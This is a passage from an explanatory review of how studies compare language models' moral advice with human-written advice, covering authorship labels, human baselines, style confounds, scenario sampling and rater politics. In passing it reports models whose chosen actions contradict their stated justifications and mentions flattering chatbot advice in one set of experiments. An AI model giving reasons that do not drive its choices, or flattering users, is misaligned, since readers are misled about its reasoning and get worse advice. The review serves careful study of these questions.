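| Model's answers | 42 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 69 of 100 |
| People's answers | 12 of 30 | 49 of 70 | 61 of 100 |
| All answers | 54 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 130 of 200 |

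The model's answers score 8 points higher than people's answers, but answers that readers think an AI wrote score 22 points lower than those they think a person wrote. Readers attribute many of the model's most popular answers to people.

The evidence for this combination is weaker than the pooled results suggest. In the personal dilemmas, the models' lead was significant only for davinci-003 and the guess gap only for davinci-002, so neither model clearly showed both.

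It is also unclear what participants liked about the models' answers. The researchers suggest that people facing a hard dilemma value deliberate reasoning. But the agreement score reflects both the verdict and the reason, and davinci-003 rejected direct harm more often than people did, so participants who also thought it wrong to push somebody off a bridge would have agreed with it more often even if its reasons were no better. The preprint, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), had described the models as much more willing than people to accept such harm for the greater good. The journal version reverses this, which makes the verdict a more plausible explanation for the models' higher agreement scores. Separate results for the verdict and the reason would help settle this.

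The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to look more human, with fewer than 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake. Participants then identified the source less than 60 per cent of the time, which was still better than chance. The guess gap remained, but participants no longer tended to favour the model in personal dilemmas. The researchers think this probably shows that the quality of the language matters. However, shortening the answers could also have removed some of their reasons, and davinci-002's original lead was not significant.

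### Why a guess cannot show what caused the rating

Garcia and his colleagues interpret the guess gap to mean that suspecting a machine wrote an answer makes readers less willing to agree with it. They compare this to favouritism towards one's own group, and they expect it to persist with newer models because it doesn't depend on how well a model writes. But the cause could also run the other way, since a reader who finds a verdict cold may conclude that a machine wrote it. Or something in the text may cause both the suspicion and the disagreement. Words such as "lives" and "save", which often appear in arguments for sacrificing one person to rescue several, predicted disagreement, and in the rewritten answers readers also took this kind of language as a sign of AI.

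Participants were also much more likely to guess "AI" when an answer was long, had no typing errors or avoided the first person. If suspecting AI authorship lowered agreement, these features should have lowered it too, but none was detectably related to agreement in the original answers. This counts somewhat against the researchers' interpretation, although the expected effect is small. If a feature raised the share of "AI" guesses by 20 percentage points, and each of those guesses lowered the chance of agreement by 15 points, overall agreement would fall by only 3 points. Longer answers may also contain better reasons, which could hide the fall.

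Mental health clinicians showed a similar guess gap in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a blind comparison of psychological advice. They gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Their guesses about the source were about as accurate as chance, so a real difference between the AI's and the experts' writing is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the clinicians may have assumed that experts wrote the answers they already liked.

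### The columnist and GPT-4, with and without names

To find out whether belief about the author changes ratings, researchers have to control what readers believe. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch did this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (March 2026), which compared GPT-4's advice with advice from Appiah's *New York Times* column.

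The researchers had first run a blind pilot in September and October 2023. It used the same kinds of raters as the 2023 paper by Terwiesch and Meincke and is probably the same study, so the two should not count as separate evidence. All 20 dilemmas appeared in the newspaper after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on Appiah's answers. They also gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a style sample, so that readers would be less likely to choose on style alone.

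Some participants saw one reply to each dilemma and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's replies averaged 0.11 points higher than the other replies, which was not a significant difference (95 per cent confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Other participants saw both replies and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57 per cent of the time, significantly more than half.

The two results are compatible. If the usefulness scores for both writers followed bell curves of equal width, a 57 per cent share of choices would imply a lead of roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. That is within the confidence interval from the ratings, so the side-by-side format may have been better at detecting a small difference.

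Lay people recruited online chose GPT-4's reply 59.6 per cent of the time, MBA students 51.3 per cent, and the academics and clergy 55.5 per cent. Only the lay panel's preference was significant. Just 11 of the academics and clergy took part in this comparison, and the margin of error for their figure runs from about a third to three quarters, which is too wide to tell whether experts agree with the public about GPT-4.

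For the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 642 people from Prolific into three groups. Each participant considered five of the same 20 dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Question | Chose the human (%) | Chose the AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 72.6 | 27.4 |
| Both replies, with their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.2 | 46.8 |
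| Both replies, without their sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.3 | 53.7 |

Because participants were assigned at random, the groups should differ only by chance in their politics, experience with chatbots and other traits. The two groups that saw advice also read the same replies and answered the same question, so the difference of 6.9 percentage points between them estimates the effect of the label (p = 0.005, statistically significant). The researchers decided who would learn the source, so disliking a reply could not have caused participants to believe that a machine wrote it.

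The participants who saw only the dilemmas said whom they would like to consult, while the others judged which of two finished texts would be more useful. Somebody could find ChatGPT's reply more useful and still want to consult a person, who can ask further questions and take responsibility for the advice. The fall from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent thus combines the effect of reading the advice with the effect of changing the question, as Meincke and his colleagues acknowledge.

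The paper describes all three percentages preferring the human's reply as levels of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is as good as a person's. The term does not fit the 46.3 per cent in the blind group, who preferred Appiah's reply without knowing which reply came from a machine.

On four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who had read both GPT-4's and Appiah's replies chose GPT-4 less often than participants who had read neither. The researchers describe these dilemmas as less emotional than the rest (one was about moving unattended gear on a beach) and note that Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

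### Aversion to the machine or respect for the expert

When Meincke and his colleagues disclosed the sources, they revealed that one reply came from an AI and also that the other came from an expert. Either fact could have moved the choices. The participants who read the advice also rated each reply for usefulness, and the coefficients from the researchers' exploratory analysis give these averages on the seven-point scale:

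| Reply | Sources disclosed | Sources hidden | Change with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah's | 5.18 | 4.94 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4's | 4.90 | 5.05 | −0.15 |

Telling raters who wrote each reply raised Appiah's ratings more than it lowered GPT-4's, and the drop for GPT-4 was not significant on its own. Much of the apparent aversion to a machine may therefore be respect for an expert. To separate the two, researchers could show another group Appiah's replies labeled only "written by a person".

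People's reservations about machines in moral roles depend on the role. In an experiment with 302 people in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants were more favourable to an AI that checked compliance with moral rules than to one that made moral decisions, by about a third of a standard deviation. When explaining their answers, 35 per cent of those who considered the checking role mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those who considered the deciding role. Others said that moral decisions are too emotional, subjective or complex to leave to a machine.

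### Labels that change beliefs but not minds

An authorship label can change how readers rate advice without changing how much the advice influences them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested this with AI-written political messages about policies. The researchers randomly told participants that the author was an AI or a human, or gave no label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, as did 89.3 per cent of those who saw the human label.

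The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 2.89-point reduction to a 0.80-point increase, so the AI label could have removed more than a quarter of the effect but is unlikely to have removed most of it.

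Two lines of work also suggest that people often follow moral advice without much regard to its source. Wolff's doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg found AI advice as persuasive as human advice, whether it recommended altruistic or selfish choices. When an AI and a person gave conflicting advice, participants went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, varied both the stated source and whether the advice came with reasons. *Justification optional*, another account of the work, gives the sample as 1,269 people. Participants did not accept advice with reasons more readily than advice without them, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a person. The researchers suspect that people use advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

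Based on these results, people who say they would rather ask a person than a chatbot may still act on what the chatbot tells them, so their stated aversion is a poor safeguard.

### Rating the adviser instead of the advice

People who know that the author is a chatbot can still disagree about what kind of adviser it is. Psychologists use the term "perceived moral agency" for the belief that something can make deliberate moral choices and be held responsible for them. In *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested whether a chatbot's conversational style affects this belief.

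The study's 447 participants, recruited from a Chinese survey website, were mostly young, urban and well educated. Each spent about six minutes in a 20-turn conversation about stress with a chatbot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma that involved either a risk of death or some lesser harm. The chatbot gave a scripted reply that either accepted harm to one person for the sake of others or refused to cause harm. Finally, participants rated the chatbot's moral agency, moral emotions and trustworthiness on seven-point scales.

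Whether a chatbot's style was warm or formal made little difference on its own to perceived moral agency or emotion, according to Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026). When the harm at stake was less serious, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. When lives were at stake, they attributed more agency and emotion to the formal one, especially when it accepted harm to one person to save others. The study had eight combinations of style, severity and reply, with about 56 people in each if the groups were equal. That is few for a pattern that depends on all three, so the result needs repeating in a larger study before anybody designs a chatbot around it.

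Participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it sacrificed one person than when it refused. Zhang suggests that they saw the sacrifice as a sign of concern for the people saved. But in Garcia and his colleagues' experiment, language about saving lives was associated with disagreement. Both can be true, since a reader may reject a choice and still think the adviser cared.

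In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, nearly all university students. Respondents read examples of personal dilemmas and imagined asking a chatbot about them. They then rated chatbots on several qualities, including agency (how far a chatbot acts on its own intentions) and morality (how far it can tell right from wrong).

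| Quality | Goes with higher ratings of | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming alive | Agency | 0.33 |
| Seeming human | Agency | 0.15 |
| Agency | Morality | 0.28 |
| Likeability | Morality | 0.21 |
| Intelligence | Morality | 0.20 |

A coefficient of 0.20 means people who rated chatbots one standard deviation higher on intelligence rated them 0.20 standard deviations higher on morality, with the other qualities held equal. Ratings of intelligence and likeability had no significant relation to ratings of agency, so respondents could think a chatbot morally capable without believing it had a will of its own.

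As with the guess gap, these are associations, and a person who already trusts chatbots may rate them highly on everything. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 people, on whether people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. It argues against treating the two as independent in people's judgements. This supports the suspicion that GPT-4 was rated higher on virtue in the study by Aharoni and colleagues partly because it sounded clever.

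### When to hide the author

Blind ratings are better for comparing texts, for example when a developer decides which of two answers a model should learn from, because a label would mix readers' opinion of the author into the score. But people still guess the source when it is withheld. Among participants who saw no label on the political messages, 39 per cent thought a human had written them and 31 per cent thought an AI had. Researchers should therefore record who participants think wrote the text, preferably after the ratings, because paying people to identify AI text while they rate draws attention to the source.

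Disclosed ratings are better for predicting how people will receive advice from a service that is open about using AI. A hospital considering a chatbot to help patients' families with difficult treatment decisions needs to know what families will think of its advice when they know it comes from an AI. It also needs to ask whether they would consult a chatbot at all, since many may not. Meincke and his colleagues suggest that organisations could let people weigh the arguments before revealing which came from an AI, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation.

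A study can measure the effects of the text and the label by randomly varying the real author and the stated author separately, so that some readers see a model's text under a person's name and others see a person's text labeled as a model's. This would show how much each affects the rating, and whether the same label lowers ratings more for one kind of text than for the other. The drawback is that researchers would have to mislead some participants about who wrote the text.

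## What a comparison with human-written text can establish

A study that varies the real author of a text needs a human-written version, and the choice of human writer can decide the result. A model may write better moral advice than a tired participant on a survey website but worse advice than a philosopher with several hours to write. The claim that a model writes better than people therefore means little unless we know who those people were and under what conditions they wrote.

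### Which humans, and how hard they tried

If raters score a model's text above that of typical writers, the result suggests what a user gains by asking a chatbot instead of an acquaintance, although the acquaintance would know the user and could ask questions. Scoring above experts is relevant to whether the model could stand in for a professional. Scoring above selected writers, such as the best students in a class, is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the researchers chose from.

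The same person also writes better or worse depending on pay, time and interest. In each experiment by Kilov and colleagues, 22 people from Prolific wrote the lay answers, with three dilemmas each. When selecting answers, the researchers looked for more than one or two words per question, which suggests that some writers had made little effort. Money may help slightly. In two pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), people answered maths questions alone or with a chatbot. With a bonus of ten cents per correct answer, average accuracy was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons. Moral essays have no answer key, so a bonus would have to depend on someone's opinion of the essay, and writers would learn to please that person.

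*TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in designing experiments, used a demanding human baseline. The researchers hired 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the task. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. None of the moral comparisons described so far reports preparing its writers this way, though Appiah presumably wrote his columns with care.

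Researchers seldom report such conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests that combine images and language. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Length limits and editing also matter because they can affect human and model text unequally, as Aharoni and colleagues' character limit did.

A newer problem is that "human" writers may use a chatbot. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of this difference may have existed before they used it. Still, if paid writers use chatbots without saying so, the human baseline may move towards the model's text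 in style and opinion.

The comparison also requires humans and models to do the same task. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no philosophers did the open-ended analysis task that the models did. Without that comparison, they say, a model that covers 60 per cent of a philosopher's rubric could be below, at or above human level.

### The best of many against the first

Choosing the best of several human answers gives the human side an advantage that grows with the number of answers. If the quality of a group's answers follows a bell curve, the best of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the group's mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of 68 about 2.4. These figures assume that the selectors and the later raters agree perfectly about quality. If the correlation between their judgements is 0.5, the advantage halves.

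In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's lead over a typical student would therefore probably have been larger than its lead over the best of 68. Kilov and colleagues compared the best of four to six lay answers with the first answer from each model. They also compared lay people with professional philosophers, but took the best of only three philosophers' answers, so selection helped the lay side more, relative to the spread within each group. This may partly explain why the philosophers, to the researchers' surprise, did no better than the public.

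Researchers can remove the imbalance by taking the first or a random answer from both sides, or the best of five from both. Taking the first answer better reflects ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot or a friend the same question five times and keep the best reply.

Selection can also introduce the selectors' politics. When several lay answers met their basic criteria, Kilov and his colleagues took the one with the most extensive and persuasive moral justifications. In one of their dilemmas, Esther is pregnant and wants to keep the baby, but her partner John insists on an abortion because they are short of money. Selectors with different views on abortion may disagree about which answer is persuasive. Every rater then sees the chosen answer as the human one, so recruiting more raters cannot correct the slant. Selectors from both political sides could choose together, but they might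 settle on the blandest answers. A random draw avoids both problems, though it lets in some poor answers.

### When style belongs in the result

Models write fluently, and readers like fluent text. Whether a comparison should control for fluency depends on the claim it is meant to support. A company that wants to know whether customers will prefer a chatbot's advice should count fluency, because customers will receive it along with the reasons. A researcher who claims that a model reasons about morals better than people do has to hold style fixed.

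The ideal design would give readers each set of reasons in each style. These hypothetical averages on a seven-point scale show what it could reveal:

| Hypothetical ratings | Student's style | Model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Student's reasons | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Model's reasons | 4.2 | 5.0 |

An ordinary comparison would show only the ratings of 4.0 and 5.0, a one-point lead for the model. The model's reasons add 0.2 points in the student's style and 0.4 in the model's own, perhaps because clear prose helps readers notice good reasons. Style therefore accounts for 60 per cent of the lead when measured with the student's reasons and 80 per cent with the model's, and more data would not narrow this range to one number.

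The two missing cells are hard to produce. Matching length, the simplest control, cannot fill them. It may also remove substance, because the model has to drop reasons to meet a limit and a student has to pad. Using only pairs that already have similar lengths avoids this but selects for unusually brief model answers and unusually long human ones.

Rewriting both texts in one style controls more features, but models do not reliably preserve meaning when they edit. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's feedback on each. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the essays more than the students' own revisions did, and in a common direction. One student argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to the drawbacks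 not outweighing the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". The researchers measured changes in meaning partly with numerical representations of text that can also change with wording, so the average shift may overstate how much the meaning changed. Still, a reversal like the one in this essay would invalidate a comparison of moral reasons.

Strict instructions create a different problem because they can remove meaning along with style. To hide who wrote a set of peer reviews, *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) told a model to remove the first person, hedges and emphatic adjectives. A second version of the instructions allowed no recommendations or evaluative stance. Such instructions may suit peer reviews, but in moral advice a hedge can express real doubt, and removing every recommendation would leave no advice.

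Crossing style with content requires someone to decide which features of a text count as style and which count as content. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports that separating the two automatically in news headlines worked poorly, because the "style" part mostly captured grammatical structure. GPT-4's appeal to rights in the robbery case would be even harder to classify.

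*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial remedy for rewrites that change more than intended. If a model rewrites negative film reviews as positive and also corrects the typing errors, comparing originals with rewrites would mix the effect of tone with the effect of spelling. *RATE* has the model rewrite each text a second time, back to its original tone, and compares the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling. For moral text, a model could rewrite a student's reasons in GPT-4's style and then back in the student's, and readers would compare those two versions.

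The method works if the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score regardless of style. A model that drops a reason whenever it simplifies a text, but never when it makes a text more formal, would break the first condition. Reber and his colleagues tested the method on reward models, so its performance with human readers is unknown.

### Ten scenarios are a small sample

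Most comparisons recruit hundreds of raters but use a few dozen scenarios at most. The usual statistical tests assess whether new raters would give the same result for the same scenarios, but readers usually want to know whether the model's text would also be rated above human-written text in other scenarios.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment about this mistake, which psychologists have discussed since the 1960s. Two experimenters each choose some nouns and verbs and test many people on them. Both get statistically significant results, but they reach opposite conclusions about nouns and verbs in general because each result depends on the words chosen. Their mistake, known as the fixed-effect fallacy, is to treat their words as if any others would have given the same result. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the problem as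 common despite many warnings.

For moral comparisons, let a model's lead run from −1, if every rater prefers the human text, to +1, if every rater prefers the model's. When all N raters judge all K scenarios, the uncertainty in the average lead is roughly:

standard error = √(scenario variance ÷ K + rater variance ÷ N)

Scenario variance measures how much the lead changes from one dilemma to another, and rater variance measures how much it changes from one person to another. A small extra term for noise in individual choices shrinks with both K and N. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5, so both variances are 0.25, and the study has 10 scenarios and 286 raters, as Aharoni and colleagues' did. The scenarios contribute 0.25/10, or 0.025, and the raters contribute 0.25/286, or about 0.0009. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.16, but it would be about 0.03 if the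 scenario term were left out.

| Scenarios | Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 286 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 2,860 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 286 | 0.116 |
| 50 | 286 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.100 |

Ten times as many raters barely help, while 50 raters with 50 scenarios do better than thousands with ten.

The figure of 0.5 assumed for scenarios is only an illustration, but the same formula shows how much GPT-4's 12-point lead on virtue could vary between scenarios and still be significant. The spread among raters in that study was about 0.24 per pair. With ten scenarios, a lead of 0.12 is significant for scenarios in general only if the standard deviation between scenarios is below about 0.16. GPT-4's lead would therefore have to be fairly similar for a robbery, a fire and a man in a skirt. The researchers' public data could be used to check whether it was. The calculation also makes it too easy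 to generalize, because it treats hand-picked scenarios as a random sample.

Researchers can legitimately make a narrower claim about only the ten scenarios, as long as they say that they are doing so. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the test questions but not on the wider range. Researchers face the same choice for every other part of a study's design. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on model judges, a reliability score rose from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same data when the analysis treated the three judges as the only ones of interest.

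Researchers who want to make the broader claim can fit a statistical model with separate random variation for raters and for scenarios. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives code for this kind of analysis and recommends comparing scores within each item, so that a hard dilemma counts against both sides equally. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a repeat of the study should use new scenarios too, and often more of them.

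### Dilemmas the model may have read

Another weakness of published dilemmas is that models may have learned them in training, along with decades of commentary. For example, Kilov and colleagues included the case of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Generations of psychology students have discussed whether he should steal it.

Kilov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 12 new dilemmas. They removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The table converts their results for spotting morally relevant features into the share of comparisons with a lay answer that each model would win:

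| Model | Published dilemmas (%) | New dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The models' advantage disappeared or reversed on the new dilemmas, which is good evidence that a lead on familiar, tidy cases may not carry over. It does not show that memory produced the original lead, because the new dilemmas were also messier, different people wrote the human answers, and the raters were mostly British instead of North American. GPT-4o had also edited the new dilemmas it answered, which may have helped it. Each experiment had only 12 dilemmas, so some of the change may come from the particular cases. A cleaner test would have the same raters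 judge tidy and messy versions of each new dilemma.

A single answer from a model is also a small sample. Kilov and his colleagues generated five answers per model and dilemma but used only the first because the five were largely alike. Their average similarity in meaning ranged from 0.58 to 0.82 across models, where 1 means very similar, so the first answer was less representative for some models than for others. Using several answers to each dilemma would show how much of a lead depends on which answer was used, but it would not be a substitute for testing more dilemmas.

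### Showing that two writers are equal

Summaries often treat "no significant difference" as evidence that two groups did equally well, which it does not establish. Kilov and colleagues found no significant difference between philosophers and lay people and concluded that they performed comparably. On drawing clear conclusions, the philosophers led by 0.10 in log-odds, which corresponds to winning about 52 per cent of comparisons. The study's p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.065, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 56 per cent. At the top of that range, the philosophers' lead would be larger than some of the leads that the study reports as significant for models.

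To show equivalence, researchers have to set a margin for differences too small to matter, then find that the whole confidence interval lies within it. If Kilov and his colleagues had set a margin of 45 to 55 per cent, this result would have narrowly failed. It would have passed with a wider margin, which is why researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the data. An interval that also allowed for the choice of dilemmas would probably be wider.

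Researchers running a comparative moral Turing test should require evidence that the machine is at most slightly worse than the human. If they instead treat the lack of a significant deficit as a pass, a small and noisy study is the easiest to pass.

### When the two sets of text lean differently

When the two sets of text differ in slant, the rater-by-text interaction can produce a human–model gap even if the texts are equally good. Suppose liberals add half a point to left-leaning texts and take half a point off right-leaning ones, while conservatives do the reverse. Score each text's slant as +1 for left, −1 for right and 0 for neither. If the model's texts average +0.5 and the human texts −0.1, they differ by 0.6, and a panel of 70 per cent liberals and 30 per cent conservatives produces this gap:

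0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.12 points in the model's favour

Liberals would rate the model's text 0.3 points above the human text, and conservatives would rate it 0.3 points below. The overall gap would vanish if the panel were balanced, or if liberal selectors had picked human texts that leaned as far left as the model's, so a tie on an unbalanced panel does not prove that the study is neutral.

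To detect such a gap, researchers need to estimate the model's lead separately for liberals and conservatives, or include an interaction between author (model or human) and rater politics in their analysis. If the lead is 0.12 in both groups, the panel's politics did not create it. If the lead differs, slant is one possible reason, but liberals might also prefer the model's style. Adding a second interaction, between each text's slant and the rater's politics, helps to separate these explanations. If this shrinks the first interaction towards zero, slant probably explains the difference. The test requires an independent measure of each text's slant and enough scenarios for slant to vary.

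### Seeming moral and being moral

Some philosophers object that even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure the wrong thing, because a text can persuade readers that its author understands a moral problem when the author is repeating familiar phrases. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing models' moral competence, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." May uses "competence" to mean producing appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the roadmap uses the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling reasoning from reproduced training data.

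The second experiment by Kilov and his colleagues supports the objection, since several models that readers had rated highly did worse when the models had to find the relevant facts themselves. But the evidence for this decline also came from readers' ratings, so such ratings can expose some failures of competence if the dilemmas are difficult in ways that test that competence.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence and found that few tested for such failures. By their assessment, only one paper had models pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. Fifty-two compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about many of the cases. Twenty-seven assessed the quality of reasoning, nearly all through human judgement, and seven used some form of moral Turing test. None checked whether the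 reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

That last gap matters because reasons and choices can conflict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues used language models to classify more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Most answers resembled the highest stages in a theory of moral development, but some models systematically chose actions that did not fit their stated justifications, which a reader who rated only the justifications would miss.

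Studies of trust or influence should measure perceived quality, because people choose and follow advisers by how good they seem. Testing only competence would have missed the danger of the flattering advice in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But this does not support the claim that high ratings show moral expertise. Even in studies of influence, ratings are only a proxy, and researchers should also measure what people do after reading the advice.

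Snoswell and his colleagues suggest asking whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it is right. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Human writers would need to take the same tests, because people also invent reasons for what they have already decided.

### What a study must report

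Some published guidance on human baselines exists, though for a different field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions of the test and any differences from the model's test. It also requires a reason whenever the human result uses a different summary from the model's, as when the best human answer faces a model's first. These requirements carry over to moral text. A study that compares a model's moral writing with people's should report:

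- who wrote the human texts, their pay, time and length limits, and whether they could use AI;
- how many answers each side produced, and who chose among them, with what politics and by what rule;
- every edit to either set of texts, and whether the claim includes style;
- the model's version and date, and how much its answers varied when asked again;
- how many scenarios there were, where they came from, whether the model could have seen them, and a standard error that allows for their selection;
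- the model's lead among liberals and conservatives separately, with the slant of both sets of text;
- for a claim of equality, the margin that the researchers chose beforehand.

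## Raters of different politics, and models trained on their ratings

When a study reports a model's lead separately for liberals and conservatives, the two numbers may differ. People with different politics may weigh different moral considerations, read the same words differently, or defend their own side. A developer who uses the ratings needs to know which of these reasons applies, because clearer instructions may help raters who misread a text but will not make people share a value.

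### How politics gets into a rating

The best-known account of differing values is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues. It sorts moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and sanctity (keeping the body or sacred things pure). Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported in 2009 that American liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, whereas conservatives drew more evenly on all five. Suppose a user asks whether to correct a grandfather's mistake in front of the family, and a chatbot says yes, because everybody deserves the same honesty. A rater who cares mostly about fairness may approve, while one who also values respect for elders may find the advice rude. Both would probably agree about a reply that tells somebody to stop hitting a dog. The theory therefore predicts a rater-by-text interaction,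 in which liberal and conservative ratings differ most on texts where the foundations conflict.

The main criticism of moral foundations theory comes from the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, who argue that people on both sides condemn what they believe to be harmful but disagree about what does harm and to whom. A conservative who objects to flag-burning, for example, may think that it damages the country. If Gray and Schein are right, an item such as "could this reply do harm?" also measures concerns that the theory classes as loyalty or sanctity. Political views may also shape foundation scores. Peter Hatemi and his colleagues surveyed the same people several times and reported in 2019 that political views predicted changes in foundation scores better than foundation scores predicted changes in political views. If so, balancing a panel of raters by foundation scores might achieve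 little more than balancing it by politics.

People can also differ over what a text means before they judge it. Shen and Rosé (2021), in *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, showed 158 Americans pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, party or place and asked which author was more likely to lean left or right. Agreement was low overall (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39), and left-leaning and right-leaning raters differed more than any other two groups in the study. Each group was less likely than the other to attribute abuse of an opponent to its own side. For example, right-leaning raters were less likely than left-leaning ones to think that a post calling Joe Biden a paedophile came from the right. Shen and Rosé suspect that raters wanted to look good, but loyalty to their side would have the same effect. These were guesses about authors, not moral ratings, but a rater who thinks a post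 came from the other side has less reason to excuse it.

### Harsh on one post, lenient on another

The standard finding on politics and harm ratings predates ChatGPT and concerns posts that people wrote. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people (for example, "I don't get government benefits just for being white"). Five used African American English, a dialect that toxicity detectors often mistake for abuse. The other five contained swearwords that weren't directed at anyone, as in a complaint about mosquito bites.

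| Kind of post | Correlation of conservatism with "offensive" | Correlation of conservatism with "racist" |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced against Black people | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| African American English | Not significant | +0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearwords | +0.17 | Not significant |

Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts more leniently than liberals did, and the swearing more strictly. A general tendency to rate severely cannot explain this pattern, because it would raise a rater's scores on both kinds of post. A researcher who used only one kind would have concluded that one group is more easily offended, and the choice of posts would have determined which group.

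Raters' specific beliefs predicted their scores better than their politics did. Offensiveness ratings of the prejudiced posts correlated at −0.51 with a scale of racist beliefs and at +0.45 with the belief that hate speech does harm. Ratings of swearing correlated more strongly with traditionalism (0.25) than with conservatism. A panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives may therefore still be unbalanced on the beliefs that predict the ratings.

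The first study used only five posts of each kind, so Sap and his colleagues ran a second with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and this time also as more offensive. Raters with more racist beliefs still gave the prejudiced posts lower scores, but conservatism did not significantly predict those scores. The strong political effect in the first study may have depended on its five prejudiced posts, or the second study, which had fewer raters, may have failed to detect it.

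Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector. On prejudiced posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people low in racist beliefs (0.17), though the difference was borderline (p = 0.056). The researchers did not study the people whose ratings trained Perspective, so the comparison does not show why its scores matched one group's ratings more closely.

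After showing that raters differ, researchers turned to how to handle the differences. *Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) summarises two approaches that Paul Röttger and his colleagues distinguished in 2022. In prescriptive labelling, every rater is meant to apply the researcher's definition of, say, toxicity, so differences count as error. In descriptive labelling, which Sap and colleagues used, raters give their own views and the differences are part of the result. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviews evidence that programs that learn each rater's perspective can do better on subjective tasks than programs trained on majority votes.

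### Model answers about gender, in two countries

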